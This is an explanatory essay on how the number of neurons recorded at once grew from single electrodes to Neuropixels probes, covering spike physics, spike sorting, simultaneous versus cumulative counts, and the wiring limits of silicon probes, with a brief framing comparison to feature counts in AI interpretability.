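# The growth of neural recording capacity, from single electrodes to Neuropixels, and its comparison with AI interpretability

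## What is counted when neurons are recorded together

Neural recording measures the electrical activity of nerve cells, or neurons, usually with fine electrodes placed in an animal's brain. In the 1950s, an experiment recorded one neuron or a few at once. Experiments now record hundreds and sometimes thousands. In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, Stevenson and Kording (2011) found that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every seven years over five decades.

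Researchers in the much younger field of AI interpretability, who try to work out what goes on inside AI models, also count what they can inspect. They chiefly count "features", patterns of internal activity that each seem to stand for one property of the input. Whether it is reasonable to hope that their counts will climb the way neuron counts did depends partly on what the neuroscientists were counting. Neuroscientists measure voltages at electrodes and infer the neurons from them, and at several steps in this process they could report a different and often much bigger number.

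### A spike, measured from outside the cell

At rest, the inside of a neuron is at about −70 millivolts relative to the fluid around it. When the neuron fires, the voltage reverses toward positive values, then recovers. Bod, Rokai and colleagues (2022), in *From End to End*, put the reversal at about a millisecond. Neuroscientists call this an action potential or, more often, a spike. Meshulam and Bialek (2024), in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, describe spikes as discrete, identical pulses, so a researcher can write down a neuron's activity as a list of spike times.

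An electrode pushed through the membrane would register the full swing, but only for that one cell. Extracellular recording leaves the cell intact: the electrode sits in the fluid nearby, where the currents of the spike cause a much smaller disturbance. Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, put its peak right beside the cell at between 0.1 and 1 millivolt. From there it shrinks roughly exponentially:

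V(r) = V₀ × e^(−r/r₀)

Here r is the distance from the cell's surface, V₀ is the peak voltage at the surface, and r₀ is the distance over which the signal drops to about 37% of its value. Experimenters measured an r₀ of about 28 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in both salamander retina and cat cortex, while a detailed simulation gave 18. With the measured value, a strong spike of 1 millivolt at the surface falls to about 0.37 millivolts at 28 micrometres, 0.1 at 64, and 0.01, or 10 microvolts, at 130. The background voltage at an electrode, which comes from thermal noise and from all the other neurons nearby, fluctuates by at least 10 to 20 microvolts, so even a strong spike is lost in it at around 130 micrometres.

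Marblestone and colleagues' general rule for an electrode's reach is r_max ≈ r₀ × ln(S), where S is the ratio of the strongest spikes to the noise, at best about 100 with the electrodes of the time. Observations fit the rule fairly well. In the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, experimenters could not detect spikes from cells more than 140 micrometres away, even after averaging many spikes. Silicon probes detected few neurons beyond 100 micrometres and none beyond 160. Because reach grows with the logarithm of S, an electrode with a ratio ten times better would reach only about 190 micrometres.

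That is where the usual range of 100 to 150 micrometres comes from, but it is an outer limit, and most neurons have a shorter range. By the same formula, a weak neuron's spike that starts at 0.1 millivolts falls to 20 microvolts at 45 micrometres. *Optimizing the Yield of Multi-Unit Activity by Including the Entire Spiking Activity* gives a rule of thumb in which amplitude falls with the square of the distance instead of exponentially, but the result is nearly the same, with about 90% of the signal gone at 60 to 65 micrometres. For *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings*, experimenters held a second electrode against a cell to know exactly when it fired, and they found large signals only from neurons within 50 micrometres of the nearest contact. The simulated neurons in *Discovering optimal features for neuron-type identification from extracellular recordings*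 produced spikes of at least 20 microvolts out to an average distance of about 35 micrometres.

Mouse cortex has about 92,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so a sphere with a radius of 35 micrometres around an electrode holds about 16 neurons, and one with a radius of 130 micrometres holds about 800. The difference is this large because volume grows with the cube of the radius.

### Sites, channels, units and neurons

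A recording site is one metal contact where a probe can sense voltage. A channel is one path through which the equipment amplifies and stores a signal. A unit is a set of spikes that an analyst, or now usually software, attributes to one neuron. A neuron is the cell, which researchers don't see in most experiments.

These numbers can differ widely on a single device. *Fully Integrated Silicon Probes for High-Density Recording of Neural Activity* (Jun, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Neuropixels probe, a silicon needle with 960 sites and 384 channels. Switches on the probe let the experimenter choose which 384 sites to read at a time. A block of 384 neighbouring sites covers about 3.8 millimetres of the 10-millimetre shank, going by the dimensions in *Recording site placement on planar silicon-based probes affects signal quality*. With one probe in an awake mouse, Jun and colleagues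 isolated 206 neurons, of which 62 were in visual cortex, 41 in the hippocampus and 103 in the thalamus. Two probes in another mouse gave a total of 741. Jun and colleagues call these neurons "putative", which is accurate because they had isolated units.

Spike sorting turns hundreds of voltage traces into a list of units. The software filters out slow voltage changes, below roughly 300 to 500 cycles a second, and then marks each jump in a trace that is large enough to be a spike. It describes each spike by a few numbers, such as its height and width on each site where it appeared. Spikes from the same neuron tend to look alike and so form a cluster, while a neuron a little further up the shank produces a different pattern of heights across the sites. Each cluster becomes a unit, called a single unit if it seems to come from one cell and a multi-unit if it mixes several. The yield of a recording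 is its number of well-isolated single units, which is always an estimate because sorting makes mistakes.

In the Neuropixels recordings, a typical site picked up spikes from about 7 neurons, yet Jun and colleagues isolated only 0.64 neurons per site. These averages are consistent because each neuron appeared on about 9.5 sites, and 0.64 × 9.5 comes to about 6 neurons per site, close to the measured 7. This overlap is useful because the software uses the pattern across sites to tell neighbouring neurons apart, but it also makes the number of sites a poor estimate of the number of neurons.

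The later probe in *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* has 4,416 sites on a 45-millimetre shank but still reads 384 at a time, so the additional sites give experimenters a wider choice of places to record from. An extreme case is the chip used on cells in a dish in *Tracking individual action potentials throughout mammalian axonal arbors*. It had 11,011 electrodes, of which the experimenters could read 126 at once, and a single neuron's signal spread over 1,200 of the electrodes.

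### Simultaneous counts and totals

A count can also grow through repeated recording. As *Multiregion neuronal activity* points out, an experimenter can insert a probe repeatedly and accumulate data from many brain regions that she never recorded simultaneously. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) cites a Neuropixels study of about 30,000 neurons in mice. Since each probe yields a few hundred neurons, that total must be a sum over many recordings. It is useful for estimating how common a type of response is, but it doesn't show that anyone can record 30,000 neurons at once with such probes.

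Totals can also count the same neuron more than once. *Loss of neuronal population organization links pathology to behavior* used electrode arrays that stayed in the brains of two monkeys for a year, and found it nearly impossible to tell whether a unit on one day was the same as a unit on the next. One monkey's array recorded an average of 104 units a session in one visual area. Over 200 sessions, that would total 20,800 units, though the array might have been recording largely the same hundred cells throughout. The paper ran its analyses within single sessions. The doubling reported by Stevenson and Kording is likewise in the number of neurons recorded at the same time.

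### Why the moment matters

Suppose an experimenter shows a mouse the same picture in 100 trials. Neuron A fires 10 spikes per trial on average, sometimes 7 and sometimes 13, and so does neuron B. If she recorded both neurons together, she can compare their spike counts trial by trial and check whether B fired more on the trials where A fired more. If she recorded A on Monday and B on Tuesday, the counts come from different trials, so she still knows how strongly each neuron responds to the picture, but not whether their firing varied together.

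Researchers use this same loss as a control. In *Response and noise correlations to complex natural sounds in the auditory midbrain* (2016), the experimenters shuffled the trials of simultaneous recordings so that each response was paired with one from a different presentation of the same sound. The correlation that survives shuffling must come from the sound, which both groups of neurons were responding to, and separate recordings would show it just as well. Subtracting it from the original correlation leaves the part specific to the individual trial, called noise correlation.

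Noise correlations are often weak, and it would be easy to conclude that they don't matter. Williams and Linderman (2021), in *Statistical Neuroscience in the Single Trial Limit*, trace much of the interest in them to an experiment from the early 1990s, in which Zohary and colleagues recorded pairs of neurons over 100 sessions in primates performing a visual task. The correlations were small, but the experimenters pointed out that even small ones could drastically change how much a population of neurons can signal. A simplified calculation makes the point. Average the responses of N equally noisy neurons, where every pair has correlation c. The average is then only as precise as one taken over

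N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × c)

independent neurons. With c = 0.1, a hundred neurons are worth about 9 independent ones, and a thousand are worth about 10. An experimenter who had recorded the same thousand neurons one at a time, and took their noise to be independent, would overstate the precision of that average a hundredfold in terms of neurons. (A cleverer weighting than a plain average can sometimes do better.)

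Some of this "noise" is a shared signal that shows up when many neurons are recorded together. Urai and colleagues give the example of an animal's engagement with its task, which rises and falls and changes the activity of many neurons together. In a recording of one neuron, these changes look like random variation from trial to trial. They also mention hippocampal replay, in which cells that fire at particular places along an animal's route later fire again in sequence, forwards or backwards. The evidence for replay is the order of spikes from different cells within tens of milliseconds, which an experimenter can establish only for cells recorded together.

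Sorochynskyi, Deny and colleagues (2021) described a partial way around the problem in *Predicting synchronous firing of large neural populations from sequential recordings*. They fitted a three-parameter model to pairs of cells of one type, recorded together in the rat retina, and found that the strength of the link between two cells depended only on the distance between them. The model then predicted noise correlations in eight other experiments from the cells' separate responses alone, and its predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.92 across 1,633 pairs. The method still needed some simultaneous recordings to fit the model, and it relied on a tissue where cells of one type behave alike. It also predicts only how strongly two cells tend to vary together, so what they did together on any particular trial remains unknown.

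### The arithmetic of doubling

If a quantity grows exponentially, its size after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the starting value and T is the doubling time. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, such growth is a straight line. Urai and colleagues give the doubling time from the 2011 survey more exactly as 7.4 years. That makes the yearly factor 2^(1/7.4), or about 1.098, so the count rises by about 9.8% a year. Over fifty years it multiplies by 2^(50/7.4), which is about 108.

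Small changes in T make a large difference over fifty years. A doubling time of exactly 7 years would give about 141-fold growth instead of 108. Rearranged as T = t × ln 2 / ln(N/N₀), the formula gives a doubling time from any two counts, provided that both count the same thing. This condition is easy to break. Bod and colleagues, for instance, apply the seven-year doubling to the number of channels and add that the number of recorded spikes should also grow steeply if signal quality holds up. Channels and neurons may well increase together for a while, but they don't have to. In the two Neuropixels recordings, one probe with 384 channels yielded 206 neurons, and two such probes yielded 741.

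When neurons are recorded simultaneously, the number of pairs grows faster than the number of neurons. N neurons form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and a 7.4-year doubling time for neurons means about 3.7 years for pairs. The number of trials has not kept pace. Williams and Linderman describe an optical recording of about 1,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, with 499,500 pairs to estimate from about 600 trials.

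## From single electrodes to tetrodes and wire arrays, 1928 to 2003

By the 1920s physiologists could record the electrical activity of a whole nerve. A nerve is a bundle of fibres, each the long extension of a single neuron, and an electrode on the bundle records the sum of their spikes. Experimenters had found that the phrenic nerve, which drives the diaphragm, produces about 70 electrical waves a second while a dog breathes in. They couldn't tell from the sum whether every fibre was firing 70 times a second in step with the others, or whether the fibres fired at some other rate and their overlapping spikes produced the waves.

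### One fibre at a time

Adrian and Bronk (1928), in *The discharge of impulses in motor nerve fibres*, used fine needles and a microscope to dissect a branch of the phrenic nerve in anaesthetised rabbits. The branch had only about 150 fibres. They split it lengthwise, cut the strands on either side, and repeated this on the middle strand until only a few fibres were left intact. They tracked their progress over a loudspeaker, because the spikes of a few fibres could be too small to see on a screen but still made faint clicks. The surviving fibres fired with no sign of change for up to two hours.

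Detecting a single fibre's spikes was easy, but Adrian and Bronk had expected isolating the fibre to be hard. They rarely cut a nerve down to one intact fibre, and instead inferred from the spikes that only one was active. In one rabbit, three fibres remained, one of them badly contorted, and the spikes came in a fairly regular series, never less than 20 milliseconds apart. When they cut such nerves further, the firing never thinned out but stopped altogether. Nerves with two or four active fibres gave spikes in obvious clumps. Analysts still reason this way. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga, 2015) treats spikes less than 2.5 milliseconds apart as a sign that a cluster mixes several neurons, since one neuron can't fire again so soon.

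A single fibre fired 20 to 30 times a second during normal breathing. When Adrian and Bronk clamped the rabbit's air tubes and it struggled for breath, the rate rose to between 50 and 80, while the size of each spike stayed the same. So a fibre can signal a stronger contraction by firing more often, which a recording from the whole nerve could not have shown.

Adrian and Zotterman (1926) had already recorded the response of a single sensory ending in *The impulses produced by sensory nerve-endings*. Garrison, Morton and Norman, in their bibliography of the history of medicine, trace to this work the idea of adaptation, in which a receptor's firing falls off while the stimulus stays the same. Joseph Erlanger, an American physiologist, found a less laborious way to record from single fibres. He explained in his Nobel lecture that he used nerves that contain few fibres to begin with, such as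 one in the frog's toe.

It is less clear who first recorded two neurons at once. According to Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, a running list of neuron counts, *Simultaneous individual recordings from many cerebral neurons* (Krüger, 1983) credits Matthews for a recording from the peroneal nerve in the frog's lower leg, published in *Specific nerve impulses* (1929). Adrian and Bronk had published traces with two and four active fibres the year before Matthews, but as examples of incomplete isolation of a single fibre. The lab's list starts around 1950, when experimenters began to use several electrodes together.

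### One electrode in the brain

To record from a single cell in a living cortex, an experimenter has to bring the electrode to the cell, because she can't tease the cell out as she can a fibre from a nerve. David Hubel's *Tungsten microelectrode for recording from single units* (1957) described an electrode stiff and sharp enough for this. The maker etches a tungsten wire to a point in a chemical bath with a current running through it, then insulates everything but the tip. More than forty years later, *Techniques for Long-Term Multisite Neuronal Ensemble Recordings in Behaving Animals* (Kralik, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2001) described making electrodes much like Hubel's and cited him for the etching. These started as rods 100 micrometres thick and tapered to about 15 micrometres half a millimetre from the tip, so they passed easily through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain.

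A small screw-driven carriage, called a microdrive, moves the electrode. In a device that Kralik and colleagues built for rats, one full turn of the screw advanced the tip by 318 micrometres. Since large spikes come mostly from neurons within about 50 micrometres of the tip, a sixth of a turn is enough to move from one neuron to another.

This made a new kind of experiment possible. The experimenter lowers the electrode until she hears a clear, large spike over the loudspeaker. She then tries different stimuli, such as a bar of light, a tone or a touch on the paw. If the cell responds, she fine-tunes the stimulus and spends the next half hour measuring the response. If not, she turns the screw and looks for another cell. Because she can adjust the stimulus to each cell, she can find out that a cell responds best to something very specific, such as a line at one angle. An experiment with a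 fixed list of stimuli could easily miss such a specific response.

The procedure also decides which neurons end up in the data, and it strongly favours the busy ones. Suppose she pauses for 10 seconds at each depth, and that neurons fire at random moments. The chance that a neuron with rate λ fires at least once in a pause of t seconds is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

P is practically 1 for a neuron that fires 5 times a second but only about 10% for one that fires once in 100 seconds, so the experimenter drives the electrode past about nine in ten such cells without detecting them. Even if she hears one, she may drop it because nothing she tries makes it fire. Rey and colleagues point out that rarely firing neurons are easy to miss even when the electrode picks up several neurons, because the spikes of busier neighbours dominate the recording. If nearly all the published cells in an area respond to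 the experimenter's stimuli, part of the reason may be that she discarded the cells that didn't.

The electrode did little harm, and one person could run the experiment, but the work was slow. In the 1960s Edward Evarts began recording from single neurons in awake monkeys performing a task. Such studies took many weeks because the experimenter had to record the cells one after another. Over months an animal may also start to perform the task a little differently, so cells recorded at the end of a study may not have been recorded during quite the same behaviour as those at the start.

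### Pairs

Experimenters could test whether two neurons' spikes were related by recording both at once, with two electrodes or with a single electrode if the neurons' spikes could be told apart. Researchers took this up in the 1960s. *Methods for identification of spike patterns in massively parallel spike trains* credits the main tool, cross-correlation, to Gerstein and Clark and to Perkel and colleagues.

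Donald Perkel, George Gerstein and George Moore set out the method for simultaneous recordings in *Neuronal spike trains and stochastic point processes* (1967).

The analyst takes each spike of neuron A in turn and notes how long before or after it each spike of neuron B came. She then piles up all these delays in a histogram, the cross-correlogram. If the two neurons fire independently and at steady rates, the histogram is flat, and each bar should hold about

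r_A × r_B × T × Δ

counts, where r_A and r_B are the firing rates, T is the length of the recording and Δ is the width of a bar. Two neurons that each fire 10 times a second, recorded for 500 seconds with bars of 1 millisecond, give about 50 counts per bar, and chance moves a bar up or down by about √50, or 7. A bar with 90 counts would be very hard to put down to chance. If it sits at a delay of 2 milliseconds, perhaps A excites B. If it sits at zero, a third neuron may be driving both.

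A shared stimulus can also produce a peak, and *Methods for identification of spike patterns in massively parallel spike trains* explains that researchers in the 1960s designed their methods to find correlations beyond that effect.

By the same formula, if the two neurons fire once a second instead of 10 times, the experimenter needs 50,000 seconds to reach the same 50 counts per bar. That is almost 14 hours of recording without losing either cell, so pair recordings favoured neurons that fire often even more than single recordings did. Pair recordings also can't show whether three neurons fire together more often than their pairwise links would predict, because that requires recording all three at once.

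Adding electrodes one by one was difficult. By 1983 engineers had built a microdrive that used a motor and piezoelectric clutches and brakes to position seven electrodes independently, and Krüger had used 30 microelectrodes together in monkey visual cortex. Such set-ups were exceptions. *Neuroelectrophysiology-compatible electrolytic lesioning* (Bray, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports that before the last few decades, experimenters recorded at most five neurons at once, typically with one, two or four electrodes.

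### Two wires, then four

An electrode usually picks up spikes from several neurons, so researchers could also raise the count by telling more of those neurons apart. This is difficult with one wire. The earliest sorting methods used spike height, but a weak neuron close to the wire and a strong one further away can produce spikes of the same height. Their shapes may differ a little, but Rey and colleagues note that height and width together still separate neurons rather poorly.

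In 1983 Bruce McNaughton, John O'Keefe and Carol Barnes introduced the stereotrode, a pair of wires twisted together. Both wires pick up a neuron's spike, but it is larger on the wire nearer to the neuron. Two neurons whose spikes look identical on one wire will therefore usually differ on the other. The tetrode extends this to four wires, with tips typically 25 to 50 micrometres apart. At this spacing, all four wires can pick up the same neuron, but the size of its spikes still differs between them.

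The amplitudes in this example are invented, in microvolts:

| | Wire 1 | Wire 2 | Wire 3 | Wire 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Neuron B | 100 | 35 | 45 | 90 |
| Neuron C | 100 | 80 | 75 | 60 |

All three neurons produce spikes of 100 microvolts on wire 1, so sorting by height on that wire alone would make them look like one busy neuron. A stereotrode made of wires 1 and 2 separates B from the others, because B's spikes drop to 35 microvolts on wire 2. It can't separate A from C, whose spikes match on both wires. Adding wires 3 and 4 separates A from C as well.

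How well they come apart depends on the noise. Treat the four heights of each spike as a point in a space with four dimensions. The distance between the average spikes of A and B is then

√(0² + 45² + 5² + 60²) ≈ 75 microvolts

If the noise on each wire has a standard deviation of 10 microvolts and is independent across wires, the two averages are about 7.5 standard deviations apart. A boundary halfway between them would assign roughly one spike in 12,000 to the wrong neuron. With only wires 1 and 2, the averages are 45 microvolts apart, and the error rate is about 1.2%. A and C are about 46 microvolts apart on the full tetrode, which gives an error rate of about 1.1%.

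Many neurons fire in rapid bursts, and the later spikes in a burst are smaller. If A's spikes shrink by 30%, to 70, 56, 28 and 21 microvolts on the four wires, they look on wire 1 like spikes from a fourth neuron. But their proportions across the four wires haven't changed, so an analyst who plots the heights sees A's cluster stretch toward zero and can still group the spikes as one cell.

There is a geometric reason to stop at about four wires. A spike's height at a wire depends roughly on the strength of the neuron's signal and the neuron's position. Strength is one unknown and position is three, so four measurements are in principle just enough to determine them, if the wire tips don't all lie in one plane. Spikes can be sorted without calculating position, though, as long as different neurons produce different patterns of heights across the wires.

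One drawback of tetrodes is that they take up four amplifiers but cover little more tissue than a single wire. The same four wires spread out would sample four separate places, so tetrodes make most sense where neurons are densely packed or where the experimenter wants to study neighbouring neurons. Pezaris (2000) adapted them to awake monkeys for the latter purpose. In a region of the parietal cortex, individual neurons responded to different combinations of a visual stimulus appearing, the monkey holding it in memory and the monkey finishing the task.

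Tetrodes also took a lot of labour. A person had to draw the boundaries between clusters by hand, a procedure called cluster-cutting, on flat plots that each showed two of the measurements. The four spike heights give six such plots per tetrode, so a dozen tetrodes give 72, and including spike width adds more. Rey and colleagues describe the work as very time-consuming and open to human bias. Clusters that are separate in the full space of measurements can also overlap in every flat plot.

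### A map of where the rat is

The hippocampus suited the tetrode well because its cells are tightly packed and neighbouring cells fire differently. Many are place cells, which fire when the animal is in one part of its surroundings and stay mostly quiet elsewhere. Rey and colleagues note that adjacent place cells can prefer locations far apart, so if spike sorting merges two of them, they look like one cell with two preferred locations.

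Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton (1993), in *Dynamics of the hippocampal ensemble code for space*, recorded between 73 and 148 hippocampal neurons at once in freely moving rats. They could accurately predict the animal's path from these neurons' activity alone. The experimenter first measures each cell's average firing rate at each spot on the floor, then finds the spot whose averages best match the firing of all the cells at a given later moment. A single place cell isn't enough because it is silent over nearly the whole floor, but a hundred cells with overlapping preferred places can narrow down the animal's position.

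An experimenter could build a similar map from cells recorded one at a time, provided that the rat ran the same way every day. She could not map the rat's first visit to a new place this way, because a place is new to a rat only once. With a single electrode, she would have had to combine the first few minutes from dozens of rats or dozens of rooms and assume that learning went the same way each time. When Wilson and McNaughton let the rats into unfamiliar space, the neurons' activity at first indicated position less reliably, but this improved quickly as the animals explored. Many inhibitory cells, which dampen the firing of others, became less active during this period, while the code for the familiar space barely changed.

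### A hundred needles

Tetrodes record in detail from a few spots. To see how activity spreads over a patch of cortex, experimenters needed many electrodes set known distances apart. Researchers at the University of Utah developed an array for this in the early 1990s. An alternative was to use chip-making methods to print recording sites on silicon shanks, but at the time these shanks were better at sampling different depths than at covering an area.

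The Utah array is a square grid of 100 silicon needles, 400 micrometres apart, cut from a single block with saws and acid. Only the tip of each needle has exposed metal. Earlier users lacked the connections or the amplifiers to read all the needles together. Rousche, Petersen and colleagues (1999), in *Examination of the spatial and temporal distribution of sensory cortical activity*, recorded all 100 channels at once in anaesthetised rats, from a 3.6 by 3.6 millimetre area of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers.

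Sorting typically gave at least one clear single unit per channel. In an example from a smaller array of 25 needles, 20 neighbouring channels yielded 25 units, with two on five of the channels and one on each of the rest. At the same rate, a full array would give about 125 units if every needle worked, but needles at the edge tended to break with handling. The tips were 400 micrometres apart, too far for one neuron's spikes to reach two needles. Rousche and colleagues therefore could not compare a spike across channels, as a tetrode allows, and had to sort spikes by their shape on a single channel.

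The needles also all go in together and stay where they land, so experimenters can't steer them toward responsive cells. When the experimenters moved four whiskers, 22 of the 100 electrodes showed some response, and these formed a strip across the array that matched the row of whiskers. Someone searching with a movable electrode would have moved on from most of the other 78 sites and never seen where the response stopped.

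Surgery took no longer than with one electrode. The experimenters opened a window in the skull 7 millimetres wide, positioned the array on the brain and used a burst from a compressed-air tool to drive it through the dura to a depth of 1 millimetre. Recording usually started about 3 hours after the first cut. Rousche and colleagues had a success rate of roughly 50 to 75% after what they call a significant learning and training phase. The needles can't reach anything deeper than 1.5 millimetres, which rules out the hippocampus and most of the rest of the brain.

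Rousche and colleagues argue that the array does no more damage than 100 separate electrodes would, each of which does little harm. They saw little swelling or bleeding after insertion, and the neurons responded to whiskers as they do in single-electrode studies. But removing the array nearly always caused bleeding and irreparable damage, which weakens the evidence because they couldn't examine the tissue properly afterwards. They also couldn't get satisfactory recordings from the same side of the brain a second time. Bray and colleagues examined pig brain tissue after inserting and removing an array without passing current through it, and found mild bleeding around small vessels and scattered dead neurons. This is reassuring about insertion, but a pig's brain is much larger than a rat's and may tolerate removal better.

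### Wires left in place

Microwires are fine insulated metal wires, cut off at the end, that a surgeon lowers into the brain in bundles or rows and cements to the skull. The animal recovers and then carries them for months, awake and moving. Unlike the Utah needles, they can reach deep structures. For *Reconstructing the engram* (1997), Miguel Nicolelis and colleagues implanted 48 microwires in the brain stem, thalamus and cortex of rats, and recorded up to 100 neurons simultaneously. Of the wires, 86% picked up at least one single neuron, and those wires averaged 2.3 neurons each. That gives about 95 neurons from 48 wires, so the best recordings were not far above the typical yield.

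Implanting monkeys took more work than implanting rats. Kralik and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had implanted up to 128 microwires in several cortical areas of New World monkeys, and they describe operations of up to 14 hours. An anaesthetised animal can't regulate its own body for that long, so they followed the routine of human neurosurgery. They ventilated the animal mechanically and monitored its heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen, temperature, blood sugar and urine, with at least one person assigned only to record the readings. Assembling the electrodes also took patience, since the builders of the rats' bundles glued each of 16 wires to its own connector pin with a dot of silver paint.

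These rat bundles had a microdrive, which gave experimenters back some of the control over electrode position they had given up with fixed wires. They could advance the bundle after surgery, while the rat was awake, and so reach neurons that hardly fire under anaesthesia. A surgeon placing fixed wires in an anaesthetised animal can't search for such neurons. But after each move, the experimenters lost the neurons they had been following and sometimes had to wait for the recording to settle.

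Nicolelis, Dimitrov and colleagues (2003), in *Chronic, multisite, multielectrode recordings in macaque monkeys*, implanted between 96 and 704 microwires in each of three macaques, in up to five areas of cortex. Three to four weeks later they isolated a total of 421 single neurons across the recordings from the three animals, with spikes averaging 115 microvolts from peak to peak and more than five times the noise. The most neurons they recorded at once was 247, in one session.

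If those 247 neurons came from the animal with 704 wires, the yield was about one neuron for every three wires, compared with roughly two per wire in the best rat recordings. Part of the difference may come from how strictly each study defined a single neuron, but the number of neurons clearly did not grow in proportion to the number of wires. Eighteen months after surgery, the experimenters could still isolate at least 58 neurons in one of the monkeys. Each wire needed its own path out of the skull to a connector. A Utah array had the same requirement, and its 100 fine wires ran from the back of the needles through a 6-centimetre cable.

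## Silicon probes and the wiring limit, 1970 to 2012

A microwire or a Utah needle has one recording site, at its tip, so each additional site requires another wire or needle in the brain. A silicon probe has many sites along a thin strip of silicon called a shank, and its designer sets the position of each site to within about a micrometre. The sites take up little room, but each needs a conductor to carry its signal out of the brain, and for four decades these conductors limited the number of sites.

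### Printing electrodes with light

Wise, Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *Wireless Implantable Microsystems*, trace the idea of silicon probes to J. L. Moll, a Stanford professor who suggested in 1965 that the methods Bell Telephone Laboratories was developing for integrated circuits might also produce electrode arrays. Researchers had been gluing metal electrodes together, but the tips spread apart in the tissue, so their exact spacing was uncertain.

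Five years later, *An Integrated-Circuit Approach to Extracellular Microelectrodes* (Wise, Angell and Starr, 1970) described working probes made by lithography. In this process, the maker coats a silicon wafer with photoresist, a lacquer that reacts to light and resists acid, then shines light on it through a patterned mask. Developing the lacquer bares parts of the wafer, so the maker can etch or plate only those parts. Wise and colleagues started with a wafer 50 micrometres thick, insulated with silicon dioxide, a kind of glass. They plated gold lines onto it, covered the lines with more glass, opened a tiny hole in the glass at the end of each line to make the recording site, and etched away the silicon around each probe.

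This method could place electrodes 10 to 20 micrometres apart, whereas multi-barrel glass electrodes had tips either less than 1 micrometre apart or more than 100. Once the masks existed, making a probe with a dozen electrodes took the same steps as making a probe with one. Each wafer produced 20 to 30 probes, and the whole process took one person a week or two.

Of 40 probes tested in five cats, 18 picked up several neurons mixed together and 7 isolated a single neuron. The silicon was probably too wide, since the two best probes were among the narrower ones, at 60 micrometres. The single-neuron spikes in the paper came from a probe with one electrode. Wise, Angell and Starr had not yet used their new way of making electrodes to record more neurons.

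### The Michigan probes

In 1970 nobody could etch silicon precisely enough to make such probes reliably in quantity. Wise moved to the University of Michigan, where he and his colleagues solved this with boron. They heated the wafer to about 1,175 °C for hours to diffuse boron into the parts that would become the probe. A chemical bath then dissolved the untreated silicon and left the probe. Wise (1998), in *Micromachined Interfaces to the Cellular World*, reports shanks 12 to 15 micrometres thick and as narrow as 20 micrometres, with the width accurate to 1 micrometre. The recording sites were now usually on the flat face of the shank instead of projecting from its tip, so one shank could record at many depths.

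A typical shank from 2004 was 60 micrometres wide and 15 thick, and had eight or more sites. Its cross-section was 900 square micrometres, or about 112 per site with eight sites. A wire 50 micrometres in diameter has a cross-section of about 1,960 square micrometres and a single site, so it displaces about 17 times as much tissue per site.

The Michigan group gave its probes away widely, which greatly helped their adoption. It had supplied over 2,500 by 1998 and over 6,000 by 2004, to more than 180 investigators. Most were fairly small, and the typical probe for a short experiment had 16 sites. The probes could also last for months; in a series of six rats, four implants still worked after 28 weeks and one after 383 days, and in each case the experiment ended for a reason other than probe failure.

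### A hundred neurons, with their positions

György Buzsáki's group at Rutgers University used Michigan probes with 64 and 96 sites to record from the hippocampus of freely moving rats over several weeks. In rat cortex, the group used a design with eight shanks 200 micrometres apart, each with eight sites near its tip. A neuron's spikes appeared on several sites of one shank but not on the neighbouring shanks. Each shank therefore worked like a tetrode with eight wires instead of four, and the experimenters knew exactly how far apart the shanks were.

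By 2004 probes with several shanks could record as many as a hundred well-separated neurons, fewer than the 247 that Nicolelis and colleagues had just recorded with microwires. *Recording Large-scale Neuronal Ensembles with Silicon Probes in the Anesthetized Rat* (2011), a guide to the technique, still gives the number as more than 100.

Silicon probes also let the experimenters locate neurons, because the position of every recording site was known. They could estimate where each neuron lay by averaging the site positions, with more weight on the sites where its spikes were larger. They could then map the neurons and use cross-correlograms to look for direct connections between them. An excitatory connection shows up as a peak in one neuron's firing just after the other's spikes, and an inhibitory connection shows up as a dip. A small share of pairs showed connections clear enough to identify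 some cells as excitatory or inhibitory, and the experimenters could use the spike shapes of those cells to classify the others.

Buzsáki thought in 2004 that much larger numbers were within reach. He estimated that an electrode in rat cortex could detect about 1,000 neurons, but that the sorting methods of the time could separate only about 100 of them, so better sorting would recover more. He also expected probes to have thinner conductors in several layers, with amplifiers and other circuits on the silicon.

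### One conductor per site

A probe without circuits of its own is called passive. Each of its sites has a separate conductor, and all of these have to pass through the top of the shank. The largest number of sites is therefore

N = L × W / p

where W is the width of the shank, L is the number of layers of conductors, and p is the pitch, meaning the width of one conductor plus the gap beside it.

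A shank 70 micrometres wide with a single layer of conductors has room for about 70 sites if the conductors and the gaps between them are each half a micrometre wide. The Michigan workshop normally used a much coarser pitch of 5 to 6 micrometres, which leaves room for 12 to 14 sites, or up to 28 with two layers.

A rat's brain is about 10 millimetres deep. A shank that long, with a site every 20 micrometres, would have 500 sites. The table shows how wide the shank would need to be with one layer of conductors.

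| Pitch | Sites on a 70-micrometre shank | Width needed for 500 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 5 micrometres (usual at Michigan in 1998) | 14 | 2.5 millimetres |
| 1 micrometre | 70 | 0.5 millimetres |
| 0.36 micrometres (lines of 0.18, as in commercial chips in 2004) | 194 | 0.18 millimetres |

Engineers can add recording sites to a silicon probe's shank only until the conductors fill it. Up to that point, *NeuroMEMS*, a review of how engineers make neural probes, states that adding sites does not make the probe larger overall. Engineers could also add more shanks, as in Buzsáki's probes, but each one makes another cut in the brain. Wise wrote in 1998 that putting more than 64 sites on an ordinary flat probe was "not tractable", even with fine conductors and a built-in cable.

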